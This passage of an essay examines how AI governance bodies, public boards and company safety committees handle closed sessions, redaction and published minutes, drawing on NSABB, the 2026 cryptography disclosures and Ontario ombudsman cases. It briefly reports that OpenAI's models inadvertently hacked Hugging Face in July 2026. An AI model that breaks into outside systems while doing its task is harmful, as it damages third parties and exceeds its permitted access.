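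Outsiders can't judge a classified briefing they haven't heard, but much of the dispute was about who had spoken, what interests they had, and who had seen the agenda. The published findings describe the speakers only by type, such as influenza experts and journal editors. A list of their names and research interests would have let readers test Osterholm's complaint without helping them with the experiments. The board had named people before. For example, NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2006) lists voting members.

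In his letter disputing how officials had run the meeting, Osterholm also disclosed an unpublished result that Fouchier had mentioned in the closed session. The board's own account had left that result out. Osterholm had sent the letter only to other members and NIH staff, but somebody passed it on, and the result became public.

The Geneva group's conclusion supports the third premise for scientific papers. Cutting a few passages doesn't protect much if experts can fill the gaps. Minutes are easier to edit than a paper because readers can understand why a committee took a decision without being able to repeat the experiment. The board published its votes and the reasons on each side, even though six members thought one of the papers was too dangerous to print.

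### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies and the US government faced a similar choice in late 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They revealed that the weaknesses existed but withheld nearly everything else.

The government made the first public statement, on 2 December. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three federal offices most concerned with cybersecurity, jointly said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They didn't name the companies or the cryptography. They also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", an assurance the White House repeated the next day. That wording doesn't rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some way off.

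Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the problem lay in the underlying mathematics. The US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, didn't have this problem. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, and didn't say which cryptography was affected.

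Both companies did reveal that they were rushing to replace the older cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this, since companies rarely move up expensive work that much without a reason.

Announcing that the weaknesses exist is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Rival laboratories and foreign governments now know that AI models can find such weaknesses, which may encourage them to search. But organisations also need to know about the danger to justify spending money on new encryption. The two companies argued that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. If so, silence would have delayed the defenders more than the attackers.

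Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company's choices are consistent with a sensible rule of publishing the method when nobody depends on the broken scheme and withholding it when many people do.

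Withholding the method prevents outsiders from checking the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that complete attacks are the easiest to verify, because the finder can hand over the code for others to run. Subtler improvements may need a computer-checked proof, and even then human experts have to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders can neither run the code nor check a proof for the December findings, so they have to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are and how little immediate danger they pose.

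The partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic announced a different and largely theoretical attack, on the newer kind of encryption. Two days later the government warned about the older kind, and the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" on the same day as the more reassuring joint statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and one US official told people they didn't have to hoard food.

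Some of this confusion was avoidable. On 5 December the companies explained that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on the newer encryption. Saying so three days earlier would have been just as useful and would probably not have helped an attacker, though officials may have needed the time to agree on the statement.

The NSA's instructions to the operators of sensitive government networks may have given outsiders a clue about which encryption method had the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told the operators to remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use. But the government hadn't approved these methods for its own use, so the NSA had other reasons to want them removed.

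The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". No published record shows who wanted to withhold what. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies' statement doesn't mention such a request. Confirming or denying it would show the public that the government and the companies might disagree about the risk, without revealing anything about the mathematics.

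### Embarrassment and late disclosure

People who close a session on safety grounds may also have something else to hide, such as a mistake, a slow response or a commercial plan, and it can be hard for readers to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the discovery dates, readers can't check whether that meant two days or two months.

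Organisations that build AI have disclosed some incidents late. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The newspaper reported that executives had seen no need for an announcement because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners.

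In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise hadn't shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

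The two cases show that companies have strong reasons unrelated to safety for delaying bad news. They don't prove that anyone used safety as a pretext, because neither company's main excuse was that disclosure would help an attacker. But a vague safety exemption would be convenient for a company that had other reasons for delay. The Homeland Security board's exemption for "sensitive" subject matter, for example, would have covered a supplier's embarrassment as easily as a weakness in the power grid.

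An attacker can use information about how an attack works. Information about how people responded to it, including when managers learned of the problem, whom they told and how long they took to act, is usually what an organisation would find embarrassing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted in a report the next month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission is useful to anyone supervising OpenAI but of very little use to a hacker. A body that withheld it for safety reasons would have to explain how someone could misuse it.

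### Harmless details that add up

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that outsiders can't always tell which details are harmless. Someone who knows roughly when each of a company's models finished training could use even the date of a discovery to work out which model made it. That might reveal how much computing power the search needed, and so whether a foreign laboratory could repeat it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have withheld the dates for this reason, or because the dates would look bad, or both.

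Details that seem harmless alone can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose a hospital board's minutes mention in January that it has consulted a specialist in speech recognition, in February that only two hospitals use a certain AI model, and in March that the supplier expects to deliver a repair in June. Together, these entries suggest which part of the system is faulty, where to attack it and how much time is left before the repair.

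If an attacker has 1,000 possible weaknesses to check and each of three facts independently rules out 80% of them, the first fact leaves 200, the second 40 and the third 8. An official who considered each fact separately might release all three, because none of them identifies the weakness on its own.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the Central Intelligence Agency withhold the names of researchers and some institutions involved in a Cold War programme. It accepted that foreign intelligence services could piece together a secret from details that looked unimportant. The case was about intelligence sources, whom Congress had protected by statute, so it doesn't automatically give an AI advisory panel the same freedom to withhold information.

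The argument has no natural limit. Any fact might be the last piece that somebody needs, so an official could use it to withhold even the date of a meeting. It is more convincing when the official can explain, at least to a judge or an inspector with the right clearance, which other facts an attacker would need and how easily the attacker could get them. The EU General Court demanded something close to this in the De Capitani cases, where a merely hypothetical risk wasn't enough.

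Insiders can't always identify the dangerous details either. All 18 voting members of the biosecurity board could read Fouchier's revised paper, question him and hear the classified briefing, yet they split 12 to 6 over whether to publish it. Their judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because they know more. But when experts disagree this much, the public has reason to ask how many were on each side and why.

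Critics also depend on combining small details, as Richardson did in the shadow report on New York's task force. If officials remove every detail that an attacker could conceivably combine with another, they will also remove the dates and names a reporter would need to discover that a warning went unanswered for six months.

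## Closing part of a meeting and accounting for it

A body can usually protect sensitive information without withholding everything. It can close one agenda item, cut a passage from the minutes, leave out names, delay publication for a few years, or let an outsider check what the public can't see. Each arrangement prevents a particular harm and does little about others. For example, leaving names out of the minutes may reassure a nervous scientist, but it won't protect a power station if the minutes explain how to attack it.

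### Closing one item or cutting one passage

The simplest arrangement is to split the agenda. At the TYPO3 Association, which supports free software for running websites, every item is public unless the board classes it as "redacted" or "confidential" during the meeting (Helmich, 2026, *Publishing Meeting Minutes of the TYPO3 Association Board*). Because the members decide at the meeting, they can judge what was actually sensitive, but outsiders get no warning and can't object beforehand. The policy also doesn't require the board to give a reason.

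It matters a good deal whether discussions are open or closed by default. During an inquiry into the European Commission's expert groups that ended in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that a group's discussions be confidential only in exceptional cases, after a majority vote and with the Commission's consent. The Commission did the reverse and let a group open its discussions if a majority voted to do so and the responsible department agreed. It argued that experts should be able to contribute freely in closed discussions, and that groups usually reach consensus "in a spirit of mutual trust".

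According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, the Commission had about 660 expert groups in February 2025. Since December 2017 they had held 178 meetings that the public could attend or watch online, or roughly one for every four groups in seven years. Under the Ombudsman's rule, some groups might still have closed their meetings, but only after a vote.

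A body can also split a single item between closed and open session. In June 2025 the council of Centre Wellington, in the Canadian province of Ontario, heard its solicitor's advice in private and then debated and voted in public. The Grand 101 reports that the provincial ombudsman approved because the council had neither voted nor instructed staff in the closed part. An AI board could likewise hear in private how a fault works and discuss in public what to do about it.

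This is hard because members have to argue in public without mentioning what they have just heard in private. They can also drift off the subject during the closed session. In another Ontario township, Lake of Bays, councillors in a closed session spent about a minute speculating about a resident's identity and discussing a Facebook group. The ombudsman ruled that this minute broke the law, according to Muskoka Radio's *Ombudsman cites LOB councilors for conduct in closed session* (2025). A chair who wants to keep a session within its stated purpose therefore has to interrupt even brief digressions.

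Redaction is more useful when nobody could have predicted the sensitive remark. Readers lose least when the body marks each cut with the interest it protects, so that they can see what is missing and ask for its release. The Bank of England's board of directors, called Court, also reviews old cuts each year. By law, Court can withhold parts of its minutes if it thinks publishing them would be against the public interest, and those parts would then normally stay secret for 20 years. *Court minutes from 2023 that were previously redacted* (Bank of England, 2026) records that Court reconsidered in December 2025 what it had withheld in 2023, and released a number of items two months later. Court was due to review the 2024 cuts in December 2026.

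The withheld items include pay, a staff survey and the cost of a new payments system. Such matters are often sensitive for a year or two, so an early review makes more sense than a 20-year wait. But the Bank doesn't give a separate reason for withholding each item, so a reader can't tell whether Court was protecting a negotiation or avoiding embarrassment.

### Leaving out names or waiting

Unattributed minutes protect members from funders and from current and future employers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, use them for their AI Consortium, where people from finance, technology and research discuss AI in financial services. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) lists the 20 members who attended the June meeting and gives each member's employer. The discussion took place under the Chatham House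 Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The minutes still contain a fair amount of argument. One member questioned whether a model's complexity should be enough to put it in a high-risk class. Some members feared that AI was developing faster than firms' rules for controlling it. The minutes also include the point that standard reports of AI incidents would help firms learn from one another's failures. The European AI Board's minutes contain far less on its safety briefing. But readers can't tell whether the member with doubts about complexity works for a bank that would save money under a looser rule, which matters because 16 of the 20 members present worked for companies.

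The Welsh Government and the European Ombudsman recommend opposite defaults for naming people in minutes. Under the Welsh principles, a board should leave names out unless it has a specific reason to include them. It must warn people before the meeting that it may name them, and anyone it quotes should be able to check the record. The European Ombudsman wanted the public to know whose views had influenced the Commission. The Commission now asks officials, in its template for expert group minutes, to record the positions that participants expressed.

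Both defaults are reasonable for the bodies they cover. Members of a Welsh public board share responsibility for running one organisation, whereas an expert group may bring together competing interests that all want something from the Commission. An AI body with company representatives is more like the expert group. The European AI Board's minutes must be "meaningful and complete", the same words used in the expert group rules, and the Ombudsman understood "complete" to include members' viewpoints. The AI Board has its own rules, but attributing views to "several members" would fit the expert groups' template poorly.

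The expert groups also have a compromise between naming every member and naming none. If a group votes on an opinion, members who voted against it or abstained can attach their reasons. This takes almost no effort, and a few groups had done it by 2017. It doesn't help when groups decide by consensus, as they usually do.

Delayed release protects people for a fixed period and then gives readers the full record. In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, whether its rate-setting committee should publish transcripts. Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England’s Monetary Policy Committee*, recommended publishing transcripts of the meeting's second day, when members explain their votes, but not of the exploratory first day. The Bank later adopted this split. He wanted the transcripts and staff briefings released after five to ten years,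 and the first day not recorded. To compensate, the minutes would set out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave each.

His method for choosing the delay is more useful to other bodies than the number he reached. He wanted members to feel free to change their minds between meetings, so the transcripts shouldn't appear during the same economic cycle, and British business cycles had averaged about six years. He also wanted members to answer for their words while they were still in office or still cared about their reputations, and the average member served about five years. The Independent reported that the Bank chose eight years, with the first transcripts due in March 2023. The transcripts for 2017 were due on 15 January 2026, according to a Bank of England news release.

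Eight years would be far too long for most AI bodies. A transcript from December 2026 would appear in December 2034, when hardly anyone would still be using the models it discussed. If members serve for three years and a decision usually proves right or wrong within two, Warsh's method suggests a delay of two or three years. As at the Federal Reserve, that delay would be less help to members who worry about their long-term reputations.

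A long delay in publication can also exceed the time documents stay online. Under the Welsh principles, boards should set a limit on how long minutes stay public. The Commission keeps a discontinued expert group's documents on its register for only five years, after which people have to request them.

Warsh advised against applying his reforms to the Bank's supervisors, who judge the safety of individual banks. These supervisors rely on confidential data from the banks and decide by consensus, and publishing their debates could undermine the bank under discussion. An AI body that inspects one company's model is in much the same position, while one that sets a general risk threshold is closer to the rate-setting committee. Many AI bodies do both, sometimes in the same meeting, so they need rules for closing individual agenda items as well as whole meetings.

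### Public summaries and confidential records

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, must by law summarise their closed sessions. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* generally requires a committee to let the public attend when it gathers information from outsiders, but allows it to meet privately for the rest of its work, such as drafting. After a private meeting, the Academy must publish a brief summary "as soon as practicable" that lists the members present, the topics and the materials they received. It can withhold the summary if publishing it would disclose information exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

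This division would suit an AI scientific panel. Companies would have to present their evidence in public, where rivals and critics could spot mistakes. The scientists could still try out conclusions in private, though the public would not see how they weighed the evidence.

The law also has an unusual penalty that bars the government agency from using the Academy's advice if the Academy doesn't comply. This gives the agency a reason to check, and no member of the public has to sue. But the penalty applies to a missing summary, and a nearly empty one may be enough to avoid it. One National Academies summary names 12 members, gives the topic as "Outline and Draft report" and lists nothing under the heading for materials. The committee may have received no documents, or nobody may have filled in the list. In 1998 the US government's audit office, GAO, found that some of the Academy's online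 information about current projects was late or incomplete, and the Academy fixed the problems during the audit.

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the US government on releasing secret records, published a better summary. Its *PIDB Executive Session held on February 18, 2026* (2026) names the nine members who attended and describes three subjects. The members reviewed their January meetings with Congress and the public, agreed on the next steps for obtaining records about the September 11 attacks, and planned a response to a recent request from Congress.

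Someone who wants the September 11 records learns from the summary that the board is pursuing them, but the summary doesn't identify the request from Congress or give a reason for meeting in private. A reason would have been particularly useful for the first subject, since it isn't obvious why a board would need secrecy to discuss how its public meeting went.

A summary that only repeats the agenda tells readers little. In July 2019 the US National Security Commission on AI issued a release about a closed meeting. The release listed the subjects of the briefings and reports but gave no specifics from them. Readers learned only that "appointed people met to discuss these very topics", as C4ISRNET's *National security commission on AI meets again* (2019) put it. The release would have been more informative if it had included even one decision or next step.

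Keeping a confidential record alongside the public summary can help members remember what they agreed and allows someone to check whether the summary was fair. The TYPO3 board keeps full minutes that only its members can read, under a non-disclosure agreement, and publishes an edited version. This helps the board remember, but the policy sets no date for releasing the full minutes and gives outsiders no right to inspect them.

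Someone may leak a second record or obtain it under a freedom of information law, and members who know it exists may become more cautious. Warsh's advice not to record the first day avoids these risks, but then nobody can compare the minutes with the discussion.

### Letting an outsider check

A body can let an outsider observe a closed session if they promise confidentiality and, for classified material, hold a security clearance. This should make it harder for the body to hide a mistake by calling it sensitive. The AI Consortium has a limited form of this practice. Four observers from the Treasury, the communications regulator and the data protection regulator attended in June 2026, but under the Bank of England's terms of reference, the co-chairs choose the observers, who may speak only when invited. All four were officials, who may be less inclined than a critic to object.

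Warsh had better access. He listened to recordings of the committee's meetings, interviewed all its current members and published his opinion of how well they worked. He found "no lack of careful preparation". Readers have to take some of this on trust, partly because the Bank's governor had appointed him and partly because he couldn't show them the recordings.

An observer who disapproves of a closed session may reveal the secret by explaining why. The biosecurity board's dispute over bird flu research showed how difficult this can be to handle. A body could let its observer publish one sentence after each closed session, stating whether the discussion stayed within the reasons for closing it. That sentence would rarely help an attacker, and if the observer refused to endorse the closure, the public would know where to press for more information.

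Ontario's ombudsman independently investigates complaints that municipal councils have met in private unlawfully. The office released ten reports on such complaints in March 2026 alone, according to The Public Record (2026). In an inquiry into one regional government, it reviewed recordings and minutes of the closed sessions and spoke to the officials involved. Without these confidential records, it would have had to rely mostly on people's memories.

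These reviews often depend on whether the council gave a proper reason. Dubé (2026), in *Investigation into a complaint about meetings held by council*, found that the municipality of Calvin had broken the law three times by closing sessions without describing the general nature of each matter. The council of Hawkesbury cited an exception for education or training to close a discussion that its agenda listed under its strategic plan. Dubé (2026), in *Investigation into a complaint about a meeting of council*, concluded that the exception did not apply.

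This kind of review is slow. Open Council's *Belleville’s Cultural Exchange Committee met behind closed doors without public notice* (2026), whose author had made the complaint, reports that the committee, which organised events with the city's sister cities, met without public notice in February 2022 and February 2023, and that the ombudsman's report came out in June 2026. The recommendations may also be unenforceable. In Heart FM's *Closed council session approved by meeting investigator*, a critic of another Ontario investigation complained that the investigator could only make recommendations.

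A reviewer who waits for complaints will also miss closures that nobody noticed. In 2025 the European Ombudsman suggested that the Commission check a random sample of its reasons for withholding expert group documents. Even a small sample can work well if bad reasons are common. If officials had no good reason for withholding one in five of these documents, a random sample of 15 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such case. If the rate were one in 20, the chance would be only 54%. The reviewer must also recognise a bad reason, and under the Ombudsman's proposal the Commission would be reviewing its own reasons.

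### Six items before an invented safety board

A hypothetical national AI safety board has seven members, four of whom have ties to AI companies. It has an independent records inspector, who can attend closed sessions, read the full minutes and order their release. The staff have asked to close all six items on the agenda for the board's 9 March meeting.

| Item | Decision | What the public gets |
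|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether a member who recently advised a company may take part in items about it | Open for the general rule; closed for its application to item 5 | The rule and a register of members' interests now; the name of anyone who withdrew from item 5 with the full minutes |
| 2. Whether to lower the risk threshold for outside testing | Open | The debate, the arguments and each member's vote |
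| 3. Why the board's annual report is four months late | Open | Everything |
| 4. A company's new test for whether a model deceives its users | Closed for the method; open for the results | The results now; the method when the company publishes it, with a review after two years |
| 5. An unrepaired fault in an AI system that public services use | Closed | A notice, reasons and a summary now; the full minutes on 1 June |
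| 6. Appointing a chief tester | Closed | The successful candidate's name once appointed; no names of the others |

Item 3 is the easiest. The staff wanted to close it because the delay is embarrassing, but nobody would be in danger if the public heard the explanation.

Item 2 is harder. Companies must pay for outside testing if their model enables beginners to complete 20% of a set of simulated break-ins. Three members want to lower the threshold to 10%, because a model can improve quickly after release. The other four think this would burden small companies without catching many more dangerous models. The staff argue that members will be franker in private, and the Federal Reserve evidence gives them some support. But the public most needs to hear about disagreement, and some members' associates would have to pay for the tests. The board therefore asks members to write down their views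 before the debate, publishes how many favoured each threshold, and records the final vote by name. If members start reading prepared speeches, the board could try the Bank of England's arrangement, in which the first day is private but has fuller minutes.

Dr Moreau has the conflict of interest in item 1, having advised the supplier of the faulty system until last autumn. Normally the board should publish this. The National Academies, for instance, must promptly and publicly disclose a committee member's relevant conflict if they decide it is unavoidable. Under the AI Consortium's terms, members must declare a conflict and the co-chairs decide how to manage it, but nobody is required to publish it.

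The board doesn't want to identify the faulty system yet. If the minutes recorded that Dr Moreau left for item 5, a reader could look her up in the register and work out who the supplier was. So the board debates the general rule in public, without mentioning item 5, and decides that anyone who has advised a company in the past two years must withdraw. It puts the closed items at the end of the day, when nobody is in the public seats to see who leaves. Four members have ties to AI companies, so recording that "one member withdrew" reveals little.

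For item 5, the board published this notice on 26 February:

> Item 5, from 14.00 to 15.00, will be closed on the ground of public security. It concerns a security fault in an AI system that public services use. The supplier has not yet repaired the fault. We will hear how it works and decide what to advise the services. You can object by writing to the records inspector by 5 March.

On the day of the meeting it published its reasons, which cover the same six parts as the earlier hospital example:

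> We voted five to one to close item 5. Few systems do this job, and our testers think someone who knew which one to examine could find the fault within a week. We considered discussing our advice to the services in public, but the advice depends on which functions they can switch off, and disclosing those would point to the fault. The closure ends on 1 June. The records inspector can review it and order us to publish sooner.

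The reasons give the numbers but not the names, because a list of six voters would identify the seventh member as the one who had withdrawn. The names are in the confidential version. A week later, the board published this entry in its minutes:

> 5. Security fault (closed). Six members attended, with two of our testers, two people from the supplier and the records inspector. One member had withdrawn because of a declared interest. The supplier found the fault on 11 January and told us on 22 February. We asked why this took six weeks, and the supplier said it had wanted to be certain. Two members thought the services should stop using the system until it was repaired. Four thought that stopping would do more harm, because staff have no other way to do the work. We voted four to two to let the services continue and sent them written precautions. The supplier will report to us every Friday.

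The supplier would probably prefer to leave out the two dates. They help the public judge how it behaved, and they are safe to publish unless someone could match them to a public event, such as an emergency update on 12 January. The records inspector can check for that. The entry ends with the release date:

> On 1 June we will publish the full minutes, the name of the system, each member's vote and the name of the member who withdrew. We may postpone this once, to 1 September at the latest, if the records inspector agrees in writing that the services are still at risk.

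A fixed date gives the supplier a reason to hurry. If the board had promised to publish "once the supplier has repaired the fault", a slow repair would have delayed publication. But a few services may still not have installed the repair by September, in which case the board should leave out the steps of the attack, mark the omission, and publish everything else.

### How bodies get around the rules

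Members can settle a question before the meeting and then approve it in public without discussion. According to the Welsh principles, publishing too much may push business into informal conversations. A common answer is to treat any gathering of enough members to take a decision as a meeting, but this is hard to enforce because investigators have to find out what people discussed when nobody took notes. In March 2025 the council of Simcoe County, Ontario, was debating a change to its own composition when 17 of its 32 members stayed away after a recess, which ended the meeting. Because the 17 were a majority, a complaint alleged that they had in effect held a private meeting. The ombudsman found no evidence of an illegal meeting, according to *Ombudsman finds no Simcoe County council collusion* (2026).

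The rule also doesn't cover a chair who telephones members one at a time. A body can require members to repeat their reasons in the formal meeting and to disclose earlier conversations with outsiders about the item. Members can still restage a debate they have already had, but their reasons will be on the record. If a board settles a disputed risk threshold in four minutes without a question, readers of the minutes can guess that the discussion took place elsewhere.

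Sub-groups are a more defensible way to move work out of public view, because large bodies need them. The usual remedy is to apply the same rules to them, as the U.S. Code (2024) does for subcommittees of advisory committees, except those that report only to their parent committee. Dubé (2026) decided in *Investigation into meetings held by the 2025 Budget Advisory Group* that the budget advisory group in Cobalt, Ontario, which met three times in spring 2025, was a committee and had to give public notice. The Commission's rules for expert groups also require departments to publish sub-groups' agendas and minutes, but the European AI Board's rules don't clearly require this.

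Equal treatment can take a lot of work, however. The AI Consortium does much of its work in small workshops, whose members are unpaid and work mostly between meetings. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority didn't expect to publish the workshops' findings when they set up the Consortium, but by June 2026 the co-chairs planned to combine them in a final publication later that year, according to the Bank of England's minutes. A member of the Consortium's staff attends every workshop meeting, which should keep the discussion on its subject but doesn't inform the public. Full minutes of each workshop would take a lot of time and still miss the work members do between meetings. It would take less time to publish any paper a sub-group sends to its parent body, with a list of the options the sub-group rejected.

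A body that decides by written procedure, usually e-mail, has no meeting for anyone to attend. It can still publish the question, the papers, the votes and each member's reasons, and it can let any member require a discussion. But outsiders will normally learn of the vote only after it is over, and a member who dislikes meetings is unlikely to ask for one.

A right to see minutes is useless if nobody takes them. A particular official should therefore be responsible for the record, and its absence should have a consequence, as under the National Academies' law, which bars agencies from using the advice. The body should also have a duty to keep the record. Until Warsh's review, the Bank of England recorded its rate-setting meetings but deleted the recordings once the minutes were published. Warsh had a serious reason for leaving the first day unrecorded, but any body that dislikes records could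 give the same reason. An outsider such as the records inspector should therefore approve each unrecorded session, and in exchange the body should publish fuller minutes, as Warsh proposed.

Some bodies keep a full record and then redact nearly all of it. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission's rules didn't require departments to reveal that they had withheld an expert group document. She suggested listing such documents in the minutes so that people could request them, and setting deadlines for publication. She also asked for a better search function, because people could find a document only if they knew the group's name and the meeting date. She closed the inquiry without making any of these suggestions binding. The Bank of England has a more regular, yearly review, but its Court is reviewing its own redactions.

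Stricter rules on redaction may also lead officials to write vaguer minutes. An entry such as "members discussed security" has no redaction to mark and no withheld passage to request. Only someone who attended the session or can read the confidential record will know how much is missing, so the inspector should be able to send the public version back for more detail.

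## Company boards and safety committees

A committee that decides whether an AI company may release a new model can affect more people than most public bodies do, but open-meeting laws don't cover it because it belongs to a private company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that company directors answer to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. People who own no shares have no general right to know what the directors discussed, even if the company's models could harm them.

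### Minutes in company law

A company's minutes serve mainly as evidence. They prove that the board approved a merger or a share issue, and they help directors show that they looked at the facts before deciding. They can also protect a director who disagreed. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, a director who opposed an unlawful dividend can avoid liability by having the dissent recorded in the minutes.

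A topic's absence from board minutes can also be evidence. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes, which contained no regular discussion of food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court inferred from this that the directors might have made no effort to oversee food safety, and let the stockholder's lawsuit continue. Directors of an AI company therefore have good reason to make sure their minutes mention safety.

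The stockholder in that case used section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets stockholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. Curiosity isn't enough, and a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it first. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right mostly to formal records, including the minutes of the board and its committees and the papers directors received before acting. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce other records, such as e-mails, so keeping proper minutes is one way to keep e-mails private.

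The company can require the stockholder to keep the minutes confidential, so the public may see them only if a lawsuit follows. Regulators can demand minutes in an investigation, and so can the other side in a lawsuit, though usually only if the minutes are relevant. For example, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that a Texas federal court refused OpenAI access to a confidential settlement between two other companies because it was irrelevant to the case against OpenAI. Companies can also generally withhold passages that contain legal advice.

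Lawyers who expect an opponent to read the minutes one day tend to record that a discussion took place and leave out what people said. For an invented AI model, the result might be:

> The committee received management's report on the safety of Model K. The directors asked questions, and a discussion followed. The committee noted the report.

Minutes that record only that the directors asked questions would help them if someone accused them of ignoring safety. But a reader couldn't tell whether the questions were about a typing error or a serious risk of misuse.

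### What three company bodies publish

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security", as Fortune (2024) reported. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) appeared in September, after a 90-day review. It named the committee's four members, including the chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, and listed five areas of recommendations. It also announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

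The update is a useful public statement of the committee's powers, but it includes little about how the committee uses them. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, but not whether members had objected or asked for changes. It also didn't list any recommendations that the board had rejected. In an interview published in Fortune (2025), Kolter described the risks his panel considers, from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health. He declined to say whether the panel had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

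It would be hard to explain how a plain yes or no to that question could help an attacker. Either answer might embarrass OpenAI, because a yes would suggest that staff had proposed releasing something unsafe, and a no might suggest that the committee approved everything.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. In 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre, would join the committee. A footnote said that, in his government job, he would withdraw from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This is more than many public bodies publish about a member's conflicts of interest. But the footnote covers only his government job, and the announcement mentions no arrangement for the committee's meetings.

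The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove some of its directors and must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors they choose can make up a majority of the board.

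Anthropic has published a description of the trust and announces new trustees, such as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge (Anthropic, 2026). The description includes no promise to publish minutes or the reasons for choosing a director, or even to announce when the trustees receive one of the required notices. If the trustees objected to a plan and the directors went ahead anyway, outsiders might never hear of it.

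Even the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust became public slowly. Anthropic disclosed that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but at first it didn't say how large those majorities had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, later obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware and shared them online, where Willison (2026) found them.

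Anthropic revealed more when it applied to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing showed that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters. The board also had a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These details show who holds power, but securities law doesn't require a company to publish what its directors say to one another.

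If the share sale goes ahead, anyone who buys even one share will be able to ask for Anthropic's board minutes, provided they have a proper purpose. That right probably won't extend to the trust's records, because the trust is a separate body that owns shares in Anthropic. OpenAI's investors face a similar difficulty because they own shares in the company, but the safety committee belongs to the charity above it, which has no stockholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and can demand their records, so they are better placed than any investor to find out what the committee decided.

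A body created by a company can publish much more, as Meta's Oversight Board does. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta funds it through a separate trust. Its charter requires a written decision with reasons in each case, and members who disagree may add their views. The published decisions don't identify the members who heard the case or who wrote minority views. Meta must carry out the ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, and must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations.

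The Oversight Board publishes the reasons for its decisions but no minutes showing how it reached them. Those reasons can still be blunt. In February 2024 it agreed with Meta's decision to leave up an altered video of President Biden, but criticised the underlying rule for covering only AI-generated videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said. Meta announced wider labelling of AI-generated content two months later.

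The Oversight Board is an imperfect comparison for a safety committee. It usually deals with posts the public has already seen, and it can't stop Meta from releasing an AI model. A safety committee discusses unreleased products and sometimes faults that haven't been fixed. That justifies leaving out some details, and perhaps waiting until the release, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's committee can't publish a short decision afterwards.

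### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

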